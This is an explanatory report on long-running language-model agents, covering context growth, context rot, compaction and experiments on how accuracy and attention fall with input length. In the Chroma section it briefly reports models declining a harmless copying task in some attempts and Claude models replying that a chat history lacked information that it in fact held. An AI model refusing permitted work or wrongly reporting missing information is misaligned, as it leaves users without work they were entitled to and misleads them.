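# Long-running AI agents, context rot and repeated tool calls, and their effect on autonomous AI research

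## How a language-model agent works and how its context fills

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by calling a large language model repeatedly. At each call, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or starting an experiment, and reads the result before choosing the next. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and AI companies also use them for AI research. A run can last for hours or days, during which the agent builds up a long record of its actions and their results. Language models use long inputs less reliably than short ones, an effect known as context rot, and agents sometimes repeat an action that has already failed. It is still unclear how much of agents' often poor performance as researchers comes from these two weaknesses and how much comes from poor judgement.

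### One step of an agent

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. It takes in a sequence of tokens, produces a continuation, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. Any continuity between calls comes from the agent's harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that runs tool calls, keeps the history and determines when the agent stops. At every step, the harness feeds the model this history of instructions, model outputs and tool results.

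*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a list containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the machine such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model then either writes a reply, which hands control back to the user, or makes a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model requests the command `cat README.md`, which prints that file. The harness runs the command and adds the model's reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the end of the list. It then sends the whole list back to the model.

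A sample run from SWE-rebench (2026) shows how copies of the same text accumulate in an agent's context. SWE-rebench is a leaderboard that compares models as coding agents on real software bugs, and until February 2026 its instructions to every model included this short run, which it prints in full. The bug is in a script that should list the first ten prime numbers but also lists 4, 6, 8 and 9. In six tool calls, the agent creates a file, pastes in the script, runs it, corrects one line, runs it again and submits. By then the history holds four copies of the sixteen-line script, three of which still contain the bug. One copy is in the bug report, one is in the agent's editing command, and the editing tool printed the other two.

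Over six steps this does no harm. But nothing in the basic cycle removes the old copies, and leaving them in place saves money. Providers store, or cache, the computation for text that a model has already processed and charge much less to reuse it. Reuse works only if the new input begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one, so if something near the top of the history changes, the provider has to recompute everything below it. Bolin explains that Codex therefore handles most mid-run changes by adding a message. If the working folder changes, for example, the harness appends a note with the new folder and leaves the outdated note in place. An agent's history therefore still contains outdated entries, and the model has to work out which entries are still current.

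### How the load grows

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and new output combined, that it can take into account at once. In a long run, the final length of the history and the total number of tokens the model has processed along the way both matter, but people often confuse them.

Suppose each step adds n tokens. After T steps the history is nT tokens long. But the model reads n tokens at the first step, 2n at the second, 3n at the third, and so on, so the total is

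n + 2n + 3n + … + Tn = nT(T + 1)/2.

When a run takes twice as many steps, its history doubles in length and the total number of tokens the model reads roughly quadruples. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs a different coding benchmark, describes the same quadratic growth. The group therefore sets separate budgets of 20 million tokens read from the cache and 2 million uncached tokens.

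*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, where a turn is one step in the sense used here. The paper gives the token count as an example of accumulated context, but it is a running total over all the turns, not the length of a single history. SWE-rebench limits every model to a window of 128,000 tokens, so no single input came near 8 million. The exact average is 8,137,372 tokens per problem, and 98.5% of them came from the cache, which means that the model had processed them before.

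The formula then gives about 680 new tokens per step and a final history of about 105,000 tokens. As a rough check, the uncached 1.5% should be close to the total amount of new text in the run. It comes to about 122,000 tokens, reasonably close to the 105,000 estimate. SWE-rebench also gives step counts for two other models, and the same calculation works for them.

| Model on SWE-rebench | Tokens processed per problem | Steps (about) | Implied new tokens per step | Implied final history |
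|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 8,137,372 | 154 | 680 | 105,000 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 3,745,323 | 98 | 770 | 76,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,056,040 | 84 | 860 | 72,000 |

The last two columns are estimates. The formula ignores the fixed instructions at the start and assumes every step adds the same amount of text. It also uses average step counts, which probably makes the estimates slightly too high, because long runs contribute disproportionately to the total. Even so, headline token counts overstate how much text a model has in front of it at any moment. Qwen3-Coder-Next processes 2.7 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.2, but its final history is only about 1.5 times as long.

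Token counts are also a poor guide to success. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the problems using about 1.3 million tokens per problem, while Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 54.4% using six times as many.

At 680 tokens a step, an agent would fill the 128,000-token window in about 190 steps. A million-token window, which several companies now sell, would last nearly 1,500 steps. By then the agent would have processed a total of over 700 million tokens, because it rereads the earlier text at every step. Caching lowers the price of this rereading, but the model must still take all of that text into account when it chooses its next action.

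The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces part of the history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length.

### Context rot, and two problems that resemble it

Context rot is the fall in a model's reliability as its input grows, even when the input fits in the context window. On 18 June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a comment by the Hacker News user Workaccount2 and described it as "coining" the term, though someone may have used it earlier. Eleven days later Willison (2025), in *How to Fix Your Context*, applied the term to four patterns of failure that the writer Drew Breunig had described. Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications, made the term popular with its report *Context Rot* (2025), published on 14 July. hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), an introduction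 to a talk by the report's first author, Chroma researcher Kelly Hong, credits her with coining the term, but the Hacker News comment predates the report.

The two early sources use "context rot" differently. The forum comment is about the clutter an agent adds to its own context. The commenter wrote that output gets worse as context grows, especially "with lots of distractions and dead ends", and that with Google's Gemini 2.5 this starts at around 100,000 tokens even when the content is good. This is one user's impression, though the average Qwen3-Coder-Next run ends at about that length. Chroma used the term more narrowly, for the effect of input length when task difficulty stays fixed, and tested 18 models for it. Its report also distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are on the right topic but do not answer the question.

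Later writers mix the two senses. Li and colleagues use "context rot" both for the sharp fall in performance with length and for the way a model's abandoned attempts mislead its later reasoning. The second sense may well matter more for a research agent, since most of what research produces is failed attempts. From here on, the term means any loss of reliability as the input grows, whatever the cause.

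Two other things go wrong in long runs, and both are easy to mistake for context rot.

An agent runs out of context window when the next input does not fit, and the harness must then either stop the run or cut something. A larger window solves this problem but would not solve context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* predicts that irrelevant material will remain a problem for windows of every size for the foreseeable future. Failure statistics can combine the two problems. If the average Qwen3-Coder-Next run ends at about 105,000 tokens, some runs probably reach the 128,000-token limit, and a table of solved problems does not separate those from runs in which the model had room left but used its history badly.

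An agent can also lose information when its context is compacted into a summary. Compaction frees up space, but the summarizer has to guess what will matter later, and Anthropic warns that a detail's importance may become apparent only after the detail is gone. Li and colleagues give an example from BrowseComp, a set of questions that take long web searches to answer. The agent had to establish four facts to work out the name of a mushroom. When the harness compacted the context after every two rounds of searching, a badly timed summary removed facts the agent had already verified, and it guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of the correct answer, "Medusa mushroom". Without compaction, the agent used its whole budget on unproductive reasoning and gave no answer.

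A forgotten fact looks much the same from the outside in all of these cases, but the remedies conflict. Shortening the history should help against context rot, but it also causes the losses in summaries. A study that reports only that an agent "forgot" something therefore doesn't show which remedy to use.

### What autonomous AI research asks of an agent

The common measure of how much an agent can do unaided is its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, times human experts on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents and their failures, cites METR's 2025 estimate that the horizon had doubled about every seven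 months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) cautions that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A time horizon does not directly measure how long the agent runs or how many tokens it reads. A task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent 50 steps or 500. The measure also requires that someone can define success, which is often the hard part in research.

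Autonomous AI research includes tasks that differ greatly in how much history the agent needs. In some, the agent tries to improve a fixed score, for example by adjusting a training program so that a small model reaches the lowest possible error within an hour of computing. Every experiment returns a number that shows whether the idea worked, so the agent can keep nearly everything it needs in a few lines, along with the best score so far and the code that produced it. Open-ended research, such as finding out why a training method that works on small models stops working on large ones, has no automatic score to measure progress. The agent must decide which experiments are worth running and whether a result means anything. It also needs to remember what it ruled out and under what conditions, because a failed experiment may be part of the eventual answer. A damaged or badly used history should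 therefore do more harm in open-ended work than in scored work. Poor judgement should also do more harm there, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a failure.

This report examines whether context rot and loops, in which an agent repeats a tool call that adds no information, are a main limit on autonomous AI research. In *Context rot*, Timothy B. Lee (2025) suggested more generally that context rot could hold back the progress of language models, just as METR's trend was leading many people to expect agents that work for days or weeks. Albayaydh and colleagues provide some support for the claim. They report studies in which performance collapsed well before the context window was full, and in which software agents in long conversations reread files and repeated calls that had already failed. A decision by the maintainers of SWE-rebench is evidence against the claim. They used to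 stop every run after 80 steps, but dropped the limit in February 2026 because, they said, new models work well with large contexts and "do not get stuck in endless loops". Their observation is about bug fixing, where runs are short compared with those in research, but it suggests that findings about loops in older models may not apply to newer ones.

If the claim is right, an agent should do worse with a long history than with a short one on the same problem, and it should recover when the harness removes stale material and keeps everything important. The logs of failed research runs should also contain cases of agents forgetting results they once had. The rival explanation is that agents fail because they choose uninformative experiments, stop while time and budget remain, or misread feedback, none of which a shorter history would fix. Comparing long runs with short ones will not tell us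 which explanation is right, because hard problems take more steps, so long runs could fail more often even if the length of the history did no harm.

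## How accuracy falls as the input gets longer

Researchers separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by asking a model the same question several times, with more text around it each time. The model gives each answer in a single call, without tools. Because the question stays the same, any consistent fall in accuracy must come from the added text.

Gregory Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test (2023) popularized hiding one sentence (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and asking the model about it. Recent models get almost everything right on this test, but models have done worse on harder tests. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu and colleagues, showed that models have more trouble with a fact near the middle of the input than with one at either end. RULER (2024), by Hsieh and colleagues, added tasks such as tracking variables and answering questions from several documents.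 Du, Tian and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on two RULER tasks for *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). As the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 63.2% on the harder task and from 90.4% to 88.2% on the easier one.

In the original needle test, the question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can succeed by matching words. A 2025 test called NoLiMa removes this shortcut. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. But a model that doesn't know where the museum is will fail at any input length. Chroma counts 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions as needing outside knowledge of this kind, and it designed its own experiments to need none.

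### Finding one sentence in a long text

Four of Chroma's experiments are variations on the needle test. The haystacks were essays by the investor Paul Graham or AI research papers. For each combination of needle and haystack, Chroma tested eight input lengths and placed the needle at 11 positions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using instructions that Chroma had adjusted until the model's grades matched human grades more than 99% of the time. Chroma builds search tools, so it benefits if readers conclude that long inputs are unreliable, but others can check the results using its published code.

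The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. Chroma measured this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For the essays, the question was what writing advice a college classmate had given. Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, with similarities to the question from 0.445 to 0.775. For the research papers the range was 0.521 to 0.829. In short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the others. The needles were therefore not too hard in themselves.

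Unlike *Lost in the Middle*, Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position. It also found that the best models' accuracy hardly declined with one combination, a needle about research papers in a haystack of essays.

In the second experiment, Chroma kept a needle that was easy to find and added distractors. In the needle, the speaker's best tip from a classmate was to write every week. One distractor was a tip from a professor, and another was a classmate's tip that the speaker no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. When they failed, GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that the text held no answer.

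The tip that the speaker no longer believed is the distractor most like an agent's history, where an outdated note about the working folder can appear above the current one. Chroma also describes an earlier test, Latent List, in which a model must find the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the input with operations that cancel each other out did more harm than padding it with print statements. An agent that makes an edit and then reverses it adds this kind of canceling pair to its history.

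The other two needle experiments changed the haystack. In one, Chroma tested whether a needle is harder to find when it is on the same subject as the text around it. When the haystack was essays, models did significantly better with needles about research papers than with needles about writing. When the haystack was research papers, the needle's subject made almost no difference, even though the two sets of needles differed more in their similarity to the haystack (0.654 against 0.394, compared with 0.529 against 0.368 for the essays). Similarity to the haystack therefore does not predict how hard a needle is to find, at least across these two collections.

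Chroma then shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better than they had with the coherent text. This is surprising because a needle might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument. Chroma offers no firm explanation, but the result matters for agents because their histories are usually coherent.

### Remembering a conversation and copying a text

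Chroma's fifth experiment was closer to ordinary use. It used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Chroma removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions and asked the remaining 306 twice, once with the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with only the relevant passages. Letting the models reason before answering improved their results in both cases but did not close the gap.

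The Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer when unsure. In one example, the user had mentioned attending a gardening workshop and, six days later, planting tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't include the dates, although it did.

The full history is about as long as the average Qwen3-Coder-Next run described earlier, so this experiment is the closest of the six to an agent's situation. It is also the least controlled, because the short version removes distractors and the need to search for the relevant passages. The gap between the two versions therefore reflects these differences as well as length.

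In the last experiment, Chroma asked models to copy out a word repeated many times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". The sequences ran from 25 to 10,000 words. Chroma scored each copy by its Levenshtein distance from the original, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. Every model got worse as the sequence grew. Models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came early, and they often kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Starting at about 500 to 750 words, Gemini models produced words that were not in the original. At around 5,000 words, the small model Qwen3-8B began writing unrelated text, such as that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

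Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied more accurately than later Claude models up to its output limit of 8,192 tokens. Some models declined the task in some attempts, including Claude Opus 4 in 2.89% and GPT-4.1 in 2.55%, and Chroma left those attempts out of the scores. The output in this experiment grows with the input, so a longer sequence also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about input length than the needle tests.

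### When a model can recite the facts and still fails

Chroma presents its accuracy results as charts and gives few numbers in the text, so its report is better evidence that accuracy falls than of how much it falls. Du and colleagues give exact numbers, and also examined whether models fail to find the relevant facts or fail to use them.

In each problem, they put filler between the facts needed to solve it and the question. One task gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The other tasks came from standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (short programs). In a separate call, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted even one wrong character as a failure. A model that passes this check can evidently find the facts.

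Du and colleagues ran this test on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral recited 99% of the variable problems, but the share it solved fell from 68% to 2%. In other cases, recitation got worse too. Mistral's exact recitations of MMLU problems fell by 28.9 percentage points, so some of its errors there could still come from failing to find the facts.

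They then replaced the essays with blank space, which contains almost nothing to distract the model. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, and the only change was the greater distance between the facts and the question. Finally, they put the blank space before the facts, so that the facts were right next to the question. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

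| Model and task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space before the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
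| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |
| Average | 66.5 | −40.6 | −23.7 | −26.2 | −13.7 |

The averages, which are not in the paper, suggest that the essays' content accounts for less than half of the drop in accuracy. Blank space lowered accuracy well over half as much as real text did, and masking the filler did not reduce the drop further. Du and colleagues are right that length does harm wherever the facts are placed, but with blank filler the average drop was much smaller when the facts were next to the question, so distance seems to matter too. Small differences in the table may be noise, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once and Mistral's GSM8K score without filler varied by about 6 points between experiments.

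With essays as filler, the first 7,500 tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points, nearly two thirds of the drop at 30,000 tokens. An agent that adds 680 tokens per step, as Qwen3-Coder-Next is estimated to do, would add 7,500 tokens in 11 steps.

The recitation check has a weakness because it tells the model to copy out the facts, which the ordinary task does not. A model might find a passage on request but not look for it while solving a problem. Du and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation as well as it fits their own. They had the model recite the relevant facts and then gave it only the recited text and the question in a fresh call. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points without filler, so shortening the input does not explain the whole gain.

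Length alone reduced accuracy much less in two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0, than in the small models, at least up to 30,000 tokens of blank filler. At that length, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, about 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none on the variable sums. Gemini lost a few points on two tasks and gained about 6 on GSM8K. The paper's results for Claude look faulty because the figures for two different tasks are identical and the MMLU score falls to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The low MMLU score suggests that the model often gave no valid answer.

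### How little irrelevant text can do harm

A later experiment shows that the amount of added text can be a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger task, with one record per message. At each step the model had to write the number of records so far, add two numbers, copy a code, and say whether the code had appeared before. Its answers stayed in the input, so the input grew throughout the run.

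Over 20 runs and 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong. When Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the model got the count wrong in all 20 runs. Serval removed each block after its step, so at step 100 the input was only about 800 tokens longer, at roughly 6,700 tokens instead of 5,900. Accuracy on the additions and copied codes did not clearly change. The model also got the count wrong in every run with a shorter block that was relevant to the task because it listed the codes already seen.

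The model's ability to recognise repeated codes declined over the run, even without added blocks. In the second half it missed 28 of 160 repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier, but only 4 of 100 from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also wrongly reported 39 new codes as repeats, compared with one in the first half. An agent about to make a tool call similarly has to recognise whether it has made the same call before. But Serval's design does not separate the effect of input length from that of the number of codes the model had to remember, and the result comes from a small model that answered without reasoning first.

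### Scores of models released in 2026

Newer models are often tested on MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), in which the input is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests. A user might ask for eight poems about the same animal, and the model then has to reproduce the third. This is much harder than finding a single needle because the other requests act as distractors.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this test with one million tokens of input, compared with 18.5% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Its successor, Opus 4.7, lost most of that gain in a comparison by the technology site All Things How. The comparison uses Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The site's figure for Opus 4.6 at one million tokens is slightly higher than The Decoder's.

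| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight similar requests, 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR, eight similar requests, 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |
| BrowseComp (long web searches) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 53.4% | 64.3% |

Both models do worse at one million tokens than at 256,000. For Opus 4.6, the share of wrong answers rises from 8.1% to 21.7%. These scores show that a strong model can still lose a good deal of accuracy well within its window, and that a newer model can be much worse than the one before it. MRCR differs from Chroma's tasks, so the scores do not show exactly how much of the 2025 effect remains.

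They also show that long-context retrieval is only loosely tied to success as an agent. Opus 4.7 lost 46 points on MRCR at one million tokens but got better at fixing software. One likely reason is that most coding runs are far shorter than that. The average Qwen3-Coder-Next run, for instance, ended at less than half the length at which Opus 4.6 still scored 91.9%. Scores on the two web-search tests, which can involve much more text, fell by 4.4 and 2.2 points. These drops are consistent with weaker retrieval doing some harm in long searches, but they are small enough that they could easily have other causes.

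Anthropic reported these figures for its own models, both of which are now old. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among that month's other releases. The newest models may well do better than Opus 4.7 on MRCR, but Opus 4.7's decline is a reason not to assume so. Fable 5.2 has the same one-million-token window as Opus 4.7, so users can still give it inputs as long as those in the harder version of the test.

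GraphWalks, another long-input test that Anthropic has used, is less useful for measuring context rot. The model receives a network of nodes labelled with random codes and has to trace its connections outward from a starting point. A longer input means a larger network, which makes the task harder, so a falling score could reflect either the added length or the added difficulty.

All of these tests leave out important parts of an agent's work. They are harder than real work in one way, because a model in a single call has only the text it was given, while an agent that has lost track of a file's contents can open the file again. They are also easier in that the tester's question tells the model what to look for. An agent about to repeat a failed experiment gets no such question and has to recall, without being prompted, that the earlier result is in its history.

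## Why longer inputs weaken a model's use of them

Almost all current language models are transformers, which relate the tokens in their input to one another through a calculation called attention. The usual explanation of context rot is attention dilution. The model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens at each step, so the relevant tokens get a smaller share when the input is longer. The arithmetic is sound, but experiments suggest that, in simple lookups, ordinary filler does much less harm than a few passages that contradict the needed one, and an agent's history can contain many such contradictions.

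### How a model shares out its attention

Before writing each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, which represents what is relevant at that point. Every token in the input has a key, which the model compares with the query, and a value, which carries the token's content. The comparison gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens).

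The weights add up to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall. The model uses these weights to average the values and passes the result on. Many units, called attention heads, do this in parallel in each layer, so no single head determines the answer.

Suppose that one token holds the evidence the model needs, and that it scores Δ higher than N other tokens, which all have the same score. The common score cancels out, and the evidence receives

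share = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N).

With Δ = 8, e^Δ is about 2,981, so the evidence gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens but only 3% among 100,000. Keeping 75% when N grows 100-fold requires e^Δ to grow 100-fold too, so Δ must rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general rule that the evidence's lead must grow with the logarithm of the input's length to guarantee it a fixed share of attention.

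Adding a rival token with the same score as the evidence, such as an outdated version of the same fact, changes the evidence's share to e^Δ / (2e^Δ + N).

| Other tokens (N) | Lead of the evidence (Δ) | Share without a rival | Share with one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 75% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 12.6 | 75% | 43% |

A large enough Δ outweighs any amount of filler, but not the rival, because the rival's score rises too. The evidence therefore never gets more than half of the attention, or 1/(k + 1) with k rivals. To exceed that limit, the model must score the evidence higher than its rivals.

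The SWE-rebench sample run described earlier left four copies of a script in the history, three of them with the bug. If an attention head gives all four versions of the line the same score, the corrected version gets at most a quarter of the attention, even though the run is only six steps long. The corrected version would have to score ln 9, or about 2.2, above the other three to get a 75% share.

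Filler tokens in real inputs have different attention scores. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats these scores as random draws from a normal distribution and shows that a single high score is enough to cap the evidence's share of attention. The highest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4. So a longer input is also more likely to contain, by chance, a filler token that scores high enough to limit the evidence's share.

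### Filler or rivals

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared the two directly in five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu kept the input's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. In one version, this text was neutral and consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. In the other, it consisted of more sentences giving secret codes for any of 51 nouns, including some that gave a different code for the river.

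Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Liu tested most fully at long lengths, still answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly with neutral inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the competing sentences, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave the river another code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly without such a sentence and 25% to 52% with at least one. Sentences about other nouns made hardly any difference.

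These errors may not be context rot, because the model had no way to tell which of the conflicting codes was intended. Liu put the original sentence at a random point in the input, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. With one rival code, Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability for the intended answer fell by an average factor of about 4, and with five rivals by a factor of about 26. Guessing evenly among the codes would give factors of 2 and 6. The excess could come from a preference for codes in certain positions, which would lower the average whenever the intended code was somewhere else. The experiment is convincing evidence that neutral text does little harm in this kind of lookup, but weaker evidence that models fail to pick out a correct answer they could have identified.

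Liu also measured how much attention the original sentence received in each of 126,473 trials, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short input. This attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while input length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. But most of the relationship between attention and loss comes from the difference between inputs with and without rivals. Among inputs without rivals, the loss varied little, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of that variation.

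The same work casts doubt on Du and colleagues' experiment with masked filler, which seemed to show that length alone lowers accuracy. When Liu masked neutral filler in the code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points, although the same filler did not lower accuracy when visible. Masking leaves a long gap in the sequence of positions. Models are not trained on such gaps, and the gap itself seems to cause the drop. Blank space is not a neutral filler either. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

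This objection does not apply to the losses that Du and colleagues found with ordinary essays. Their tasks required the model to calculate or reason with the facts after finding them, whereas Liu's required it only to copy a number. Longer inputs may therefore impair reasoning more than lookup, as Liu acknowledges.

### Does lost attention cause the errors?

A model might attend less to the evidence in a long input but fail for a different reason. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), which examines how models represent position, cautions that a weakness measured inside a model needs separate evidence of its effect on the output. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the model's attention and then check whether its answers change.

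In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guardrail models, which label a text as safe or unsafe. They put a short unsafe passage into harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total from 250 to 32,000 words. In six models, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When they filled the whole input with copies of the passage instead, its share was higher at 32,000 words than at 250. This was almost inevitable, because the only other text was the fixed instructions. The accuracy results are more informative. Across 15 guardrails, the share of unsafe inputs detected fell by 51 percentage points with Wikipedia filler. With the repeated passage, it still fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, which dilution by other text can't explain.

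Chen and colleagues then multiplied the attention to the passage in a small set of heads that had consistently focused on it. Multiplying by two, four and eight raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change in random heads had almost no effect. So attention affects the answer, but this change recovered only a small part of the loss.

A second intervention doesn't require anyone to mark the evidence in advance. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which the model follows a path through a list of connections, looking up one at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy per step fell from nearly perfect to about 20%. The added text had the same format as the evidence, so the task tests the effect of competing text as well as length. Yet the model's retrieval heads, the 1% to 2% of attention heads that specialise in finding text in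 the input, still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps. The model had located the evidence, but attention on it had fallen sharply.

Ye and colleagues used these heads to pick out the relevant tokens and raised those tokens' scores in every head, which has the same effect as raising Δ in the formula. At 128,000 tokens, this improved results on the long-input tests MRCR and LongBench v2 by up to 25% in relative terms, which would turn a score of 40% into 50%. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), models without working retrieval heads lost track of names, required formats and their own chains of reasoning, which would be serious problems for an agent.

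Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, concluded the opposite, that falling attention mostly accompanies failure without causing it. They tested small models, such as GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, at distances of 5 to 100 tokens, and found that average attention had already fallen by 82% to 92% at 80 tokens. They raised the attention scores of function words and punctuation, which they suspected of relaying information along a sentence. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, based on two runs.

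This is a fair test of the idea about function words. But commas and prepositions don't carry the facts, and extra attention to them leaves less for the words that do, so the dilution account doesn't predict an improvement. Dangal and Shakya also checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens.

They also argue that how fast a model's attention falls does not predict how well it picks out a target name from among three similar ones. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the target first in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They describe this as the reverse of what falling attention would predict, but Llama's attention had fallen further (by 90%, against 82% for OPT), so the model that lost more attention did worse. Both models improved as the target moved further away, which is a better objection to the dilution account, though the distractors were also further apart in those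 trials.

### Interference from earlier values

Competing items in an agent's history usually have an order, and the latest version of a file is the current one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a standard memory test of this effect. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 variables and then asked for the latest value of each. Unlike in Liu's task, there was always one correct answer.

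As the number of updates per variable rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. At first, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values barely helped. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the length of the context window had no significant effect.

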